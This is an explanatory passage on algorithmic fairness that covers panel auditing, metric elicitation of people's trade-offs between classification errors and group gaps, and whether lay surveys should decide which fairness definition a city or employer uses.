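Bechavod and Roth replace the single auditor with a panel, partly because people may agree more easily on a panel than on one person. A violation counts if a chosen share of the members object. For example, five auditors might tolerate gaps of up to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 percentage points between Maya's chance and Leo's.

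| Objections required | Largest gap the panel permits |
|---|---|
| One | 5 points |
| Three | 20 points |
| Five | 60 points |

In each case, the panel's decision about this pair matches that of one particular member. Bechavod proves that this is true of any rule under which further objections can't cancel a violation, except rules that always or never find one. The decisive member can differ from pair to pair. Requiring three objections protects the program from one or two extreme members, but not from a prejudice that most of the panel shares. If all five must object, a single prejudiced member can block a complaint by staying silent. If one objection is enough, the most sensitive member decides, as when Ilvento uses the smallest distance that any arbiter gives.

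Each member of a panel also usually has to do more work than a single auditor. Suppose three auditors all object to the gap between Maya and Leo, and each also objects to a different second pair. If each reports only one pair, they may all report their second pairs, and the program won't detect that they agree about Maya and Leo. Bechavod therefore requires members to report all of their objections, except under rules that let one member's objection decide the outcome.

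## How can comparisons between classifiers reveal how people weigh errors against group gaps?

*Metric elicitation* uses comparisons between whole classifiers to estimate how many extra mistakes someone would accept to narrow a gap between groups. Judgments about pairs of people can't show this, because a pair of applicants has no error rate. A person sees the errors that two classifiers make and says which classifier she prefers. From a series of these answers, a program estimates the formula she seems to use to score classifiers. The conjoint experiments estimated a similar trade-off for the average respondent, while metric elicitation estimates it for one person, with each question based on her earlier answers.

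### Finding one angle

The simplest version, from Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, ignores groups. It assumes that a person scores a classifier by

score = cos θ × TP + sin θ × TN

where TP and TN are the shares of all applicants who are true positives and true negatives. (Later versions use rates instead. In the example below the weights are the same either way, because half the applicants are qualified.) At θ = 0°, only selecting qualified people matters. At 90°, only rejecting unqualified people matters, and at 45° the two matter equally. One angle is enough to describe both weights because doubling them would not change which classifier she prefers.

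Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified, and correctly estimates each one's chance of being qualified. These chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the employer hires everyone whose chance is above a cutoff t, it rejects 500t² qualified applicants and hires 500(1 − t)² unqualified ones. Each angle θ has its own best cutoff, sin θ/(sin θ + cos θ), so the program can search for a person's angle by asking which hiring rules she prefers.

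Suppose she considers rejecting a qualified applicant three times as bad as hiring an unqualified one, although she may never have stated it that way. Her angle is then about 18.4°.

| θ | Cutoff | Qualified rejected | Unqualified hired | 3 × rejected + hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 11.25° | 17% | 14 | 348 | 390 |
| 22.5° | 29% | 43 | 250 | 379 |
| 33.75° | 40% | 80 | 180 | 420 |
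| 45° | 50% | 125 | 125 | 500 |
| 67.5° | 71% | 250 | 43 | 793 |
| 90° | 100% | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |

The program starts without this information. It divides the interval from 0° to 90° into quarters and shows her pairs of neighboring rules, starting from the low end, until she prefers the one with the lower angle. It then keeps the half of the interval around her favorite and repeats the process there.

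| Round | Interval | Her answers | Questions | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° to 90° | 22.5° beats 0° and 45° | 2 | 0° to 45° |
| 2 | 0° to 45° | 22.5° beats 11.25° and 33.75° | 3 | 11.25° to 33.75° |
| 3 | 11.25° to 33.75° | 16.9° beats 11.25° and 22.5° | 2 | 11.25° to 22.5° |
| 4 | 11.25° to 22.5° | 16.9° beats 14.1° and 19.7° | 3 | 14.1° to 19.7° |

After ten questions the midpoint is 16.9°, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.3 instead of 3. Each further round takes at most three questions and halves the interval. The search works because her satisfaction rises steadily up to her own angle and falls after it. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no other method needs substantially fewer questions.

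### Ten people and a cancer test

Hiranandani's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, describes a trial of this simplest version with ten people. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) report the same trial in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* and call it the first implementation of the method. The participants were aged 25 to 28, and all had a graduate degree or were studying for one. Half said they had no expertise in machine learning. The participants compared systems for diagnosing cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts of 100 patients. The trial included no protected groups.

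All ten gave more weight to detecting cancer than to clearing healthy patients. The estimated ratio was between 6 and 7 to 1 for six of them, about 2 to 1 for two, and 31 to 1 for the other two. The 31 to 1 estimate is very rough because the search stopped once the interval for the smaller weight was at most 0.05 wide, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to about 60 to 1.

Afterwards, each participant compared 15 pairs of randomly chosen systems. The estimated score predicted between 73% and 100% of a participant's choices, and 91% on average. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for judging these figures, but one can be worked out from geometry. The differences between the paired systems were equally likely to point in any direction, so two scores whose angles are 18° apart should rank about a tenth of the pairs differently. For a participant with a ratio of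 7 to 1, plain accuracy would predict about 80% of the choices, and the rule "fewest missed cancers" about 95%. Most participants said in interviews that they had preferred the system with fewer missed cancers. The check therefore doesn't show that the program captured their trade-offs any better than this rule would have.

The interviews support asking people for comparisons, because every participant knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse.

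### Adding the gaps between groups

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend the method to protected groups. For a yes-or-no decision about groups A and B, they assume that a person tries to minimize

cost = (1 − λ)(a₁ FNR + a₂ FPR) + λ(b₁ |FNR(A) − FNR(B)| + b₂ |FPR(A) − FPR(B)|)

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The formula has three unknown parts: the penalties for errors, a; the penalties for gaps between groups, b; and the balance between errors and gaps, λ, which ranges from 0 (only errors matter) to 1 (only gaps matter). When λ is 1, the formula measures how far a classifier is from equal opportunity if b₂ is zero, or from equalized odds if b₁ and b₂ are both positive. With more than two groups, each pair of groups has its own gap penalties.

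Suppose a person's cost, before rescaling, is FNR + FPR + 0.3 × the FNR gap + 0.1 × the FPR gap, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.18. She compares two of the hiring rules from the beginning, where 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are qualified.

| | 45 from each group | TPR and PPV both 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| FNR, all applicants | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| FPR, all applicants | 13.6% | 16.4% |
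| FNR gap | 25.0 points | 0 points |
| FPR gap | 21.4 points | 21.4 points |
| Her cost | 39.9 | 38.5 |

Hiring 45 from each group makes fewer errors of both kinds, but she narrowly prefers the alternative because it has no gap in false negatives. If her penalty for such a gap were below about 0.24, she would prefer hiring 45 from each group.

The program recovers the three parts in order:

1. **Costs of errors.** It shows only classifiers with the same error rates in both groups. The gaps are zero, so her answers depend on a alone, and the search for one angle finds it.
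2. **Penalties for gaps.** The difficulty here is the absolute value, because the effect of an extra error changes when the gap changes direction. To prevent this, the program keeps one group at an extreme, for instance by hiring everyone in B. A then always has the higher FNR and the lower FPR.
3. **Balance.** It sets every group but one to coin flips, gives the remaining group error rates above 50%, and searches for λ much as it searched for θ.

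The second step is easiest to follow if each group has half of the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones. When the employer hires everyone in B, another point on A's FNR adds 0.8 to her loss, 0.5 for the errors and 0.3 for the wider FNR gap. Another point on A's FPR adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, because it narrows the FPR gap. The search can find only the ratio of these increases, which is 2. When the employer instead rejects everyone in B, the increases are 0.2 and 0.6, a ratio of one third. Only penalties of 0.3 for the FNR gap and 0.1 for the FPR gap produce both ratios.

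### Why the questions stay close to a coin flip

The program should present only error rates that some classifier can achieve. For example, an employer with imperfect information can't reduce both error rates to 0%. The achievable pairs of rates for a group form a convex region, because an employer can reach any pair between those of two classifiers by choosing between the classifiers at random. The region is larger for a group whose outcomes are easier to predict, so a pair that is possible for A may be impossible for B.

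A coin flip, with an FNR and FPR of 50%, is possible for every group. If the data allow any prediction better than chance, every point in some circle around the coin flip is also possible, so the program can give either group any rates inside the circle. Each set of weights has exactly one best point on the circle's edge, in the direction set by those weights, so a person's favorite point reveals her weights. With more than two possible outcomes, the circle becomes a sphere.

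This simplifies the proof but makes the comparisons awkward for the respondent. Hiranandani and colleagues used a circle with a radius of 0.2 in their simulations, and the best balanced classifier in that circle still gets about 36% of both qualified and unqualified people wrong. To reveal her penalties for gaps, a person would have to choose between two employers who both hire everyone in group B. To reveal λ, she would compare classifiers that do worse than a coin flip for one group. Someone who finds both options outrageous may choose for reasons that have little to do with how she would judge a realistic classifier.

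### How many questions, and how many mistakes?

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. The table uses the formula from the simulations, which estimated the angles to within 0.001 radians.

| Possible outcomes | Groups | Error costs | Gap penalties | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 550 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 6,000 |
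| 5 | 5 | 20 | 200 | 68,000 |

People don't need such precision. With the cancer trial's tolerance of 0.05, at most three questions per round, and no repeated passes, the smallest case would take about 65 questions. Assuming the same penalties for every pair of groups would also reduce the number of questions for five groups from 3,600 to 550.

The guarantee still holds if a person answers wrongly when two classifiers have nearly the same total. Round 4 of the hiring example shows why such a mistake can be harmless. The rules at 16.9° and 19.7° have totals of 375 and 376, and without rounding their order would be reversed. The opposite answer would have left an interval from 16.9° to 22.5°, which also contains her true angle.

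The same flatness limits how precise the estimate can be. On a circle with radius ρ, a point δ radians from her favorite is worse by only about ρδ²/2. If the radius is 0.2 and she can't tell when a point is worse by less than 0.01, all points within about 18° of her favorite look equally good to her. For the person with a ratio of 3 to 1, that range extends from a ratio of about 4 to 3 up to almost ignoring unqualified hires.

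The guarantee doesn't cover careless answers about clear differences. If she had mistakenly preferred 45° to 22.5° in round 1, the program would have kept the interval from 22.5° to 67.5° and could never have estimated a ratio above 2.4. The adaptive test by Srivastava and colleagues handles such mistakes better, because later answers can outweigh an early one.

All the evidence for the version with groups comes from simulated respondents. Hiranandani and colleagues generated 100 random formulas for weighing errors against group gaps for each combination of two to five outcomes and two to five groups. They had a computer compare classifiers according to each formula, and from its answers they recovered weights close to the true ones. In another simulation, with 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets, the recovered formulas produced almost the same rankings as the true ones, while common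 defaults such as accuracy matched them less closely. Like simulations of other methods, these don't show whether real people follow such a formula.

### Squared gaps

In the formula with absolute gaps, narrowing a gap from 20 points to 19 counts as much as closing a one-point gap. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) allows penalties that grow with the square of the gap, so the penalty for a 20-point gap can be 25 times the penalty for a 4-point gap, instead of 5 times. Its formula can also include the product of two gaps, so it can represent a person who objects more strongly when one group gets more errors of both kinds than when each group gets more errors of one kind.

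The program treats the curved formula as approximately straight within a small region and uses the earlier search to find the slope there. It repeats this in several regions and combines the slopes. Without groups, a decision with k possible outcomes takes a number of questions proportional to k² log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. With groups, the program repeats the procedure for each pair of groups. The tests again used simulated respondents.

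It is uncertain whether people's penalties grow this way. In the follow-up experiment by Mourali and colleagues, support for giving up accuracy rose by about 3.5 percentage points per point of gap as the gap grew from 4 to 10 points, and by about 2.3 per point as it grew from 10 to 20. If people were penalizing the squared gap, support would probably have risen faster at larger gaps. But these figures are averages over many people, and an individual's penalty could grow differently.

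### Setting the threshold directly

A person could also skip the comparisons and set the cutoff herself. In the hiring example, someone who chooses a cutoff of 25% behaves as if rejecting a qualified applicant were three times as bad as hiring an unqualified one. People set their own cutoffs in the interactive tool by Hsiao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania.

The project has two research questions. The first is which *Pareto-optimal* settings, where no metric can improve unless another gets worse, people perceive as fair. The second is whether the design of the procedure can influence what people perceive as fair. For example, a slider's starting position or the metrics displayed beside it could steer people, like the guiding questions in Kandul and colleagues' experiment.

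Wharton's Mack Institute lists the work by Hsiao and colleagues as a funded research proposal. The public description covers the tool and the two questions but includes no sample size or findings, so it is not yet evidence about what people prefer.

Setting a threshold is much quicker than answering 65 questions, but the result is harder to interpret. Someone might lower a threshold because she minds rejecting qualified people or because doing so narrows a gap between groups, and the threshold alone doesn't show which. The comparisons separate these motives by first showing her classifiers without any gaps.

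### Elicited weights or a named definition?

Weights elicited from comparisons between classifiers show how many extra errors a person would accept to achieve equal opportunity, which picking that definition from a list doesn't show. They can also represent someone who cares about both error gaps but minds one three times as much as the other. The person doesn't have to understand a definition, which many participants in Saha and colleagues' studies failed to do, but she does have to read the rates. With two groups, each question involves eight percentages, and she would face dozens of such questions.

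The formula also leaves out much of what people ask for. When 18 lay people chose fairness metrics for a lending model in *EARN Fairness*, nine put a measure of individual fairness first, seven applied a group measure to subgroups, and only two preferred ordinary group fairness. The program could treat each subgroup as a separate group by asking more questions, but it can't represent individual fairness, because the formula gives the same score to any two classifiers with the same group rates.

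The formula also can't express some group definitions of fairness. It assigns no penalty when both error rates are equal across groups, but demographic parity, predictive parity and error parity can still be violated in that case if base rates differ. Squaring the gaps doesn't help, and with two groups, neither version can represent a person who minds a gap more when it disadvantages a particular group.

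If a person's real standard is one of these, the program will still return weights. Suppose a follower of demographic parity answers questions about the employer's two groups, with base rates of 60% and 30%. In the first step, the program shows her only rules that have equal error rates in both groups and assumes that she sees no gap. But she looks at the selection rates:

| Rule offered for | FNR | FPR | Selected from A / B | Gap she sees |
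|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30% | 50% | 62% / 56% | 6.0 points |
| 22.5° | 32% | 42% | 58% / 50% | 7.8 points |
| 45° | 36% | 36% | 53% / 44% | 8.5 points |
| 90° | 50% | 30% | 42% / 36% | 6.0 points |

She prefers 0° to 22.5°, so the program keeps the lower half. She prefers 0° again in every later round, and the search ends there, as if she cared only about qualified people who are turned away. If the program had started its comparisons from the other end, her answers would have led it to 90°, as if she cared only about unqualified people who are hired. Extra questions like the 15 in the cancer trial could expose the error, but only if the researchers also test how well a simpler rule predicts the same answers.

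## Should lay judgments decide which definition is used?

Suppose a city plans to use risk scores in bail decisions and surveys its residents first. They understand the question, and 60% of them prefer equal false positive rates to demographic parity. The city could use this result in at least four ways:

- to choose the definition, by adopting equal false positive rates because most residents prefer them
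- to veto definitions, by ruling out any that most residents reject and selecting among the rest on other grounds
- to explain a choice it has already made, by finding out which objections it needs to answer
- to inform deliberation, by giving the answers and the reasons behind them to the council or citizens' panel that decides

Srivastava and colleagues argued that lay judgments should decide which definition is used, because the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context. Cooper (2020) objects in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* that this assumes people are good judges of fairness and agree with one another. Even if the argument fails to justify choosing a definition by survey, it may still justify a more modest use of lay judgments.

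### Moral intuitions as a test

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) hold that a theory of justice needs evidence like any other theory, and that the evidence consists of people's moral judgments. They consider a rule untenable if its prescriptions differ significantly from those judgments.

They tested nine rules for dividing goods, mostly on applicants to the Hebrew University. In one problem, Jones and Smith must share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want only for the vitamin F. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Other applicants read a version about taste, in which Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, and Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. The two versions have the same mathematical form, so the values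 in the table apply to both.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Value to Jones / Smith | Chosen, vitamins (163 people) | Chosen, taste (122 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 / 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 / 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 / 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 / 750 | 8% | 24% |
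| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 / 600 | 2% | 35% |

When the fruit provided vitamins, a large majority gave both men the same amount, but when it was a matter of taste, the most popular division was the one with the highest total value. None of the nine rules can match both results, because each uses only the numbers and so gives the same answer in both versions.

The group definitions of fairness have the same limitation, since the same counts give the same result whether the decision is about hiring or jailing someone. If people judge those cases differently, no single definition will match their judgments in both. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* cites a 2017 study that similarly concluded that fairness has no "unique, globally approved" definition.

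A popular rule can lose support in an extreme case. In another version, Smith's body got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so equalizing the vitamins would have left each man with about 200 milligrams. Only 38% of 52 respondents chose to equalize them. A city should therefore also ask residents about a definition's worst consequences. Residents who like equal false positive rates in general may reject them if the city achieves them by jailing more low-risk people.

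This kind of test is better for rejecting rules than for choosing one, because it can eliminate a rule without showing that the remaining rules are right. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also don't treat the judgments as final. They adopt the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust principles and judgments to fit each other, so a good enough theory can eventually justify rejecting some of the judgments.

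Anyone who would ignore intuitions altogether has to explain what else could support a definition. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect predictor, and even this objection relies on an intuition. Surveys can at least show whether people outside the field share that intuition.

In *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, Konow (2003) examines how well each of the major theories of justice describes the fairness preferences of impartial people, and finds that no single theory describes them well. Konow concludes that people weigh need, efficiency and what individuals deserve for their own choices, and that the weights depend on the context.

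Konow also describes an experiment in which 150 students compared imaginary societies. Their judgments of which society was fairer depended most on how closely pay followed work, but their choice of where to live depended most on the minimum salary. A city that uses a survey to ask which definition is fairest may therefore get a different answer than if it asked which definition it should use.

### Legitimacy

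People are more likely to accept an authority and obey the law if they think its procedures are fair, according to research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, argue that this makes lay views of algorithms matter, both because a democracy should respond to its citizens' preferences about procedures and because an algorithm may fail if people consider it unfair and don't cooperate with it.

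The research on compliance is about procedures, such as whether officials are neutral and treat people with respect. It doesn't show that defendants would obey a court more readily if its risk scores satisfied equal opportunity instead of demographic parity. Most defendants would probably never learn which definition the court used. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment also varied the procedure, in scenarios about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants rated decisions fairest when officials used an algorithm's prediction but always did their own analysis, and least fair when the decisions were fully automated.

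Legitimacy is therefore a weak reason to let a survey choose the definition. It is a better reason to explain the choice and to rule out any definition that people find objectionable enough to resist. But explanations may have little effect on whether people think a result is fair. Hosseini and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing goods in which explaining the procedure and outcome did not make people consider the result fairer, but letting them change the result did. This suggests that people want some control over the decision, which is a reason to involve them before the city makes it.

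The argument also has the awkward implication that a city could achieve the same effect by presenting a bad rule attractively, if perceived fairness matters only because it produces compliance. Hosseini's added condition, that people must be able to verify a solution as well as accept it, would make this harder.

### Can a majority be wrong?

The average of many people's guesses at an ox's weight can be remarkably close to the truth. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that averaging moral judgments is different, because no measurement can check the result. The paper's example is prejudice against Roma, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A model trained on the average judgment there could learn the prejudice.

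Fairness definitions are often meant to protect a minority from the majority's treatment of it, so letting the majority choose the definition could defeat that purpose. An unrestricted veto has the same problem, because a prejudiced majority could block the rule that protects its victims. One remedy is to let lay people's objections add protections but not remove them. However, when places are scarce, protecting one group may leave fewer places for another, so someone would still have to judge which objections are legitimate.

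Majorities are not always hostile to such protections. Lima and colleagues found that both liberals and conservatives condemned algorithms that favor privileged groups, though they acknowledge that some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. Experts and officials can be prejudiced too, so excluding the public doesn't remove prejudice from the decision. Counting votes hides the prejudice behind them. Deliberation has an advantage here because participants have to give reasons, and others can challenge those that rest on prejudice.

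Another objection is that survey respondents usually have nothing at stake. Yaari and Bar-Hillel admit they have no evidence that people would divide real goods as they divided the imaginary fruit, but they consider the hypothetical answers more relevant to justice. Konow seeks judgments from people without a personal stake, because those who stand to gain tend to call whatever benefits them fair. But someone who has never faced a bail hearing may not know what a week in jail does to a person's job or family. That is a reason to let people with experience inform the decision, even if they shouldn't make it alone.

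The law may prohibit what a majority wants. Lima and colleagues argue that an algorithm that explicitly favors marginalized groups would probably be illegal in the United States, given recent decisions against affirmative action in university admissions. They think European Union law might allow it, because it takes more account of existing disadvantage. An American employer who used a lower cutoff for one group to achieve demographic parity could therefore break the law even if every respondent approved.

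But the law doesn't fully determine which definition to use. Demographic parity describes a result, and an employer may be able to get closer to it legally, for example by recruiting more widely. Several other definitions may also be legal to use. Laws also change, so survey results that an employer can't legally act on today might still be useful to legislators.

Finally, a majority may be too narrow to settle which definition to use. In most of Harrison and colleagues' comparisons, neither bail model had a clear lead. Yaari and Bar-Hillel found an even closer split when they asked how to divide a $1,000 estate between two brothers, one convinced it was worth $1,200 and the other $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each brother $500, and 48% gave them $600 and $400 respectively, so that each would believe he had received half. Choosing the more popular option would overrule nearly half the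 respondents, and neither option is unpopular enough to rule out. The respondents' reasons for each option would still be useful to whoever has to explain the decision.

### Whose judgments count?

Saxena and colleagues say they studied the general public because algorithmic decisions affect it. Cooper suggests giving more weight to the community that a decision affects most. Lima and colleagues' bail experiment shows that the two approaches can produce different answers. White participants rated an algorithm that favors marginalized groups as badly as one that favors privileged groups. Participants of other races rated the algorithm that favors marginalized groups as highly as one that treats everyone alike. About two thirds of the sample was White, so the overall result looked like a rejection of the algorithm that favors marginalized groups.

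It is also unclear who counts as affected. A court's errors affect both the defendants it wrongly jails and the victims of crimes committed by people it wrongly releases. These groups may want different error rates, and one person can belong to both. Race is only a rough guide to who is affected, since most people of any race have never had a bail hearing.

Restricting the survey to people who understand the definitions would favor those with more education. Someone who understands base rates can say whether two definitions conflict, but this gives her no special authority on how bad it is to be wrongly jailed, where experience matters. A city could explain the definitions to the people it wants to hear from instead of excluding those who fail a test.

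### What averaging loses

Once a city has decided whom to ask, it has to combine conflicting answers. One proposal comes from work on the Moral Machine, an online project in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Researchers estimated the weight that each person gave to features of the victims, then averaged the weights. A city could do the same with the weights that people give to errors and to gaps between groups.

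Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging gives a minority less than its share of influence. They assume two groups whose members all agree with one another, and describe each group's weights as a direction. The angle between the directions measures how much the groups disagree. Here is what their model implies for a minority of 30%:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs of options they rank differently | Disputes the minority wins |
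|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The more the groups disagree, the less often the minority gets its way, and strategic answers can reduce its influence further. When their views are 90° apart, the majority could report a view about 25° further from the minority's than its real one. The average would then match the majority's real view, and the minority would win no disputes. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever both groups have settled on answers that neither wants to change.

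Other ways of combining the answers also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate, but in this model the majority always decides the result, even when everyone is honest. Picking one respondent at random and adopting her weights gives the minority a 30% chance of deciding, in proportion to its size, but it ignores everyone else, which is hard to defend when people's freedom depends on the result. Pooling constraints, as Jung and colleagues do, can force equal treatment that neither side asked for.

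The tendency to favor majorities also appears in real data. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compared ways of combining preferences across countries, using Moral Machine answers and options chosen because the countries disagreed about them. A single model trained on everyone's answers performed much like a vote in which the most widely approved option wins. Proportional methods can give a minority its share over a long series of decisions, but they are less helpful to a city that adopts one definition and applies it to everybody.

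Feffer and colleagues conclude that better formulas won't reconcile conflicting values and that people also need ways to debate those values. Hosseini cites experiments in which people considered allocations fairer after discussing them as a group. But discussion may not produce agreement about protected groups. Lima and colleagues had some participants read two paragraphs about historical discrimination before rating the algorithms, and this had no significant effect on their ratings. The result suggests that a city shouldn't expect a few facts to settle the disagreement, but it doesn't show that deliberation would fail, because reading two paragraphs is much less than a debate.
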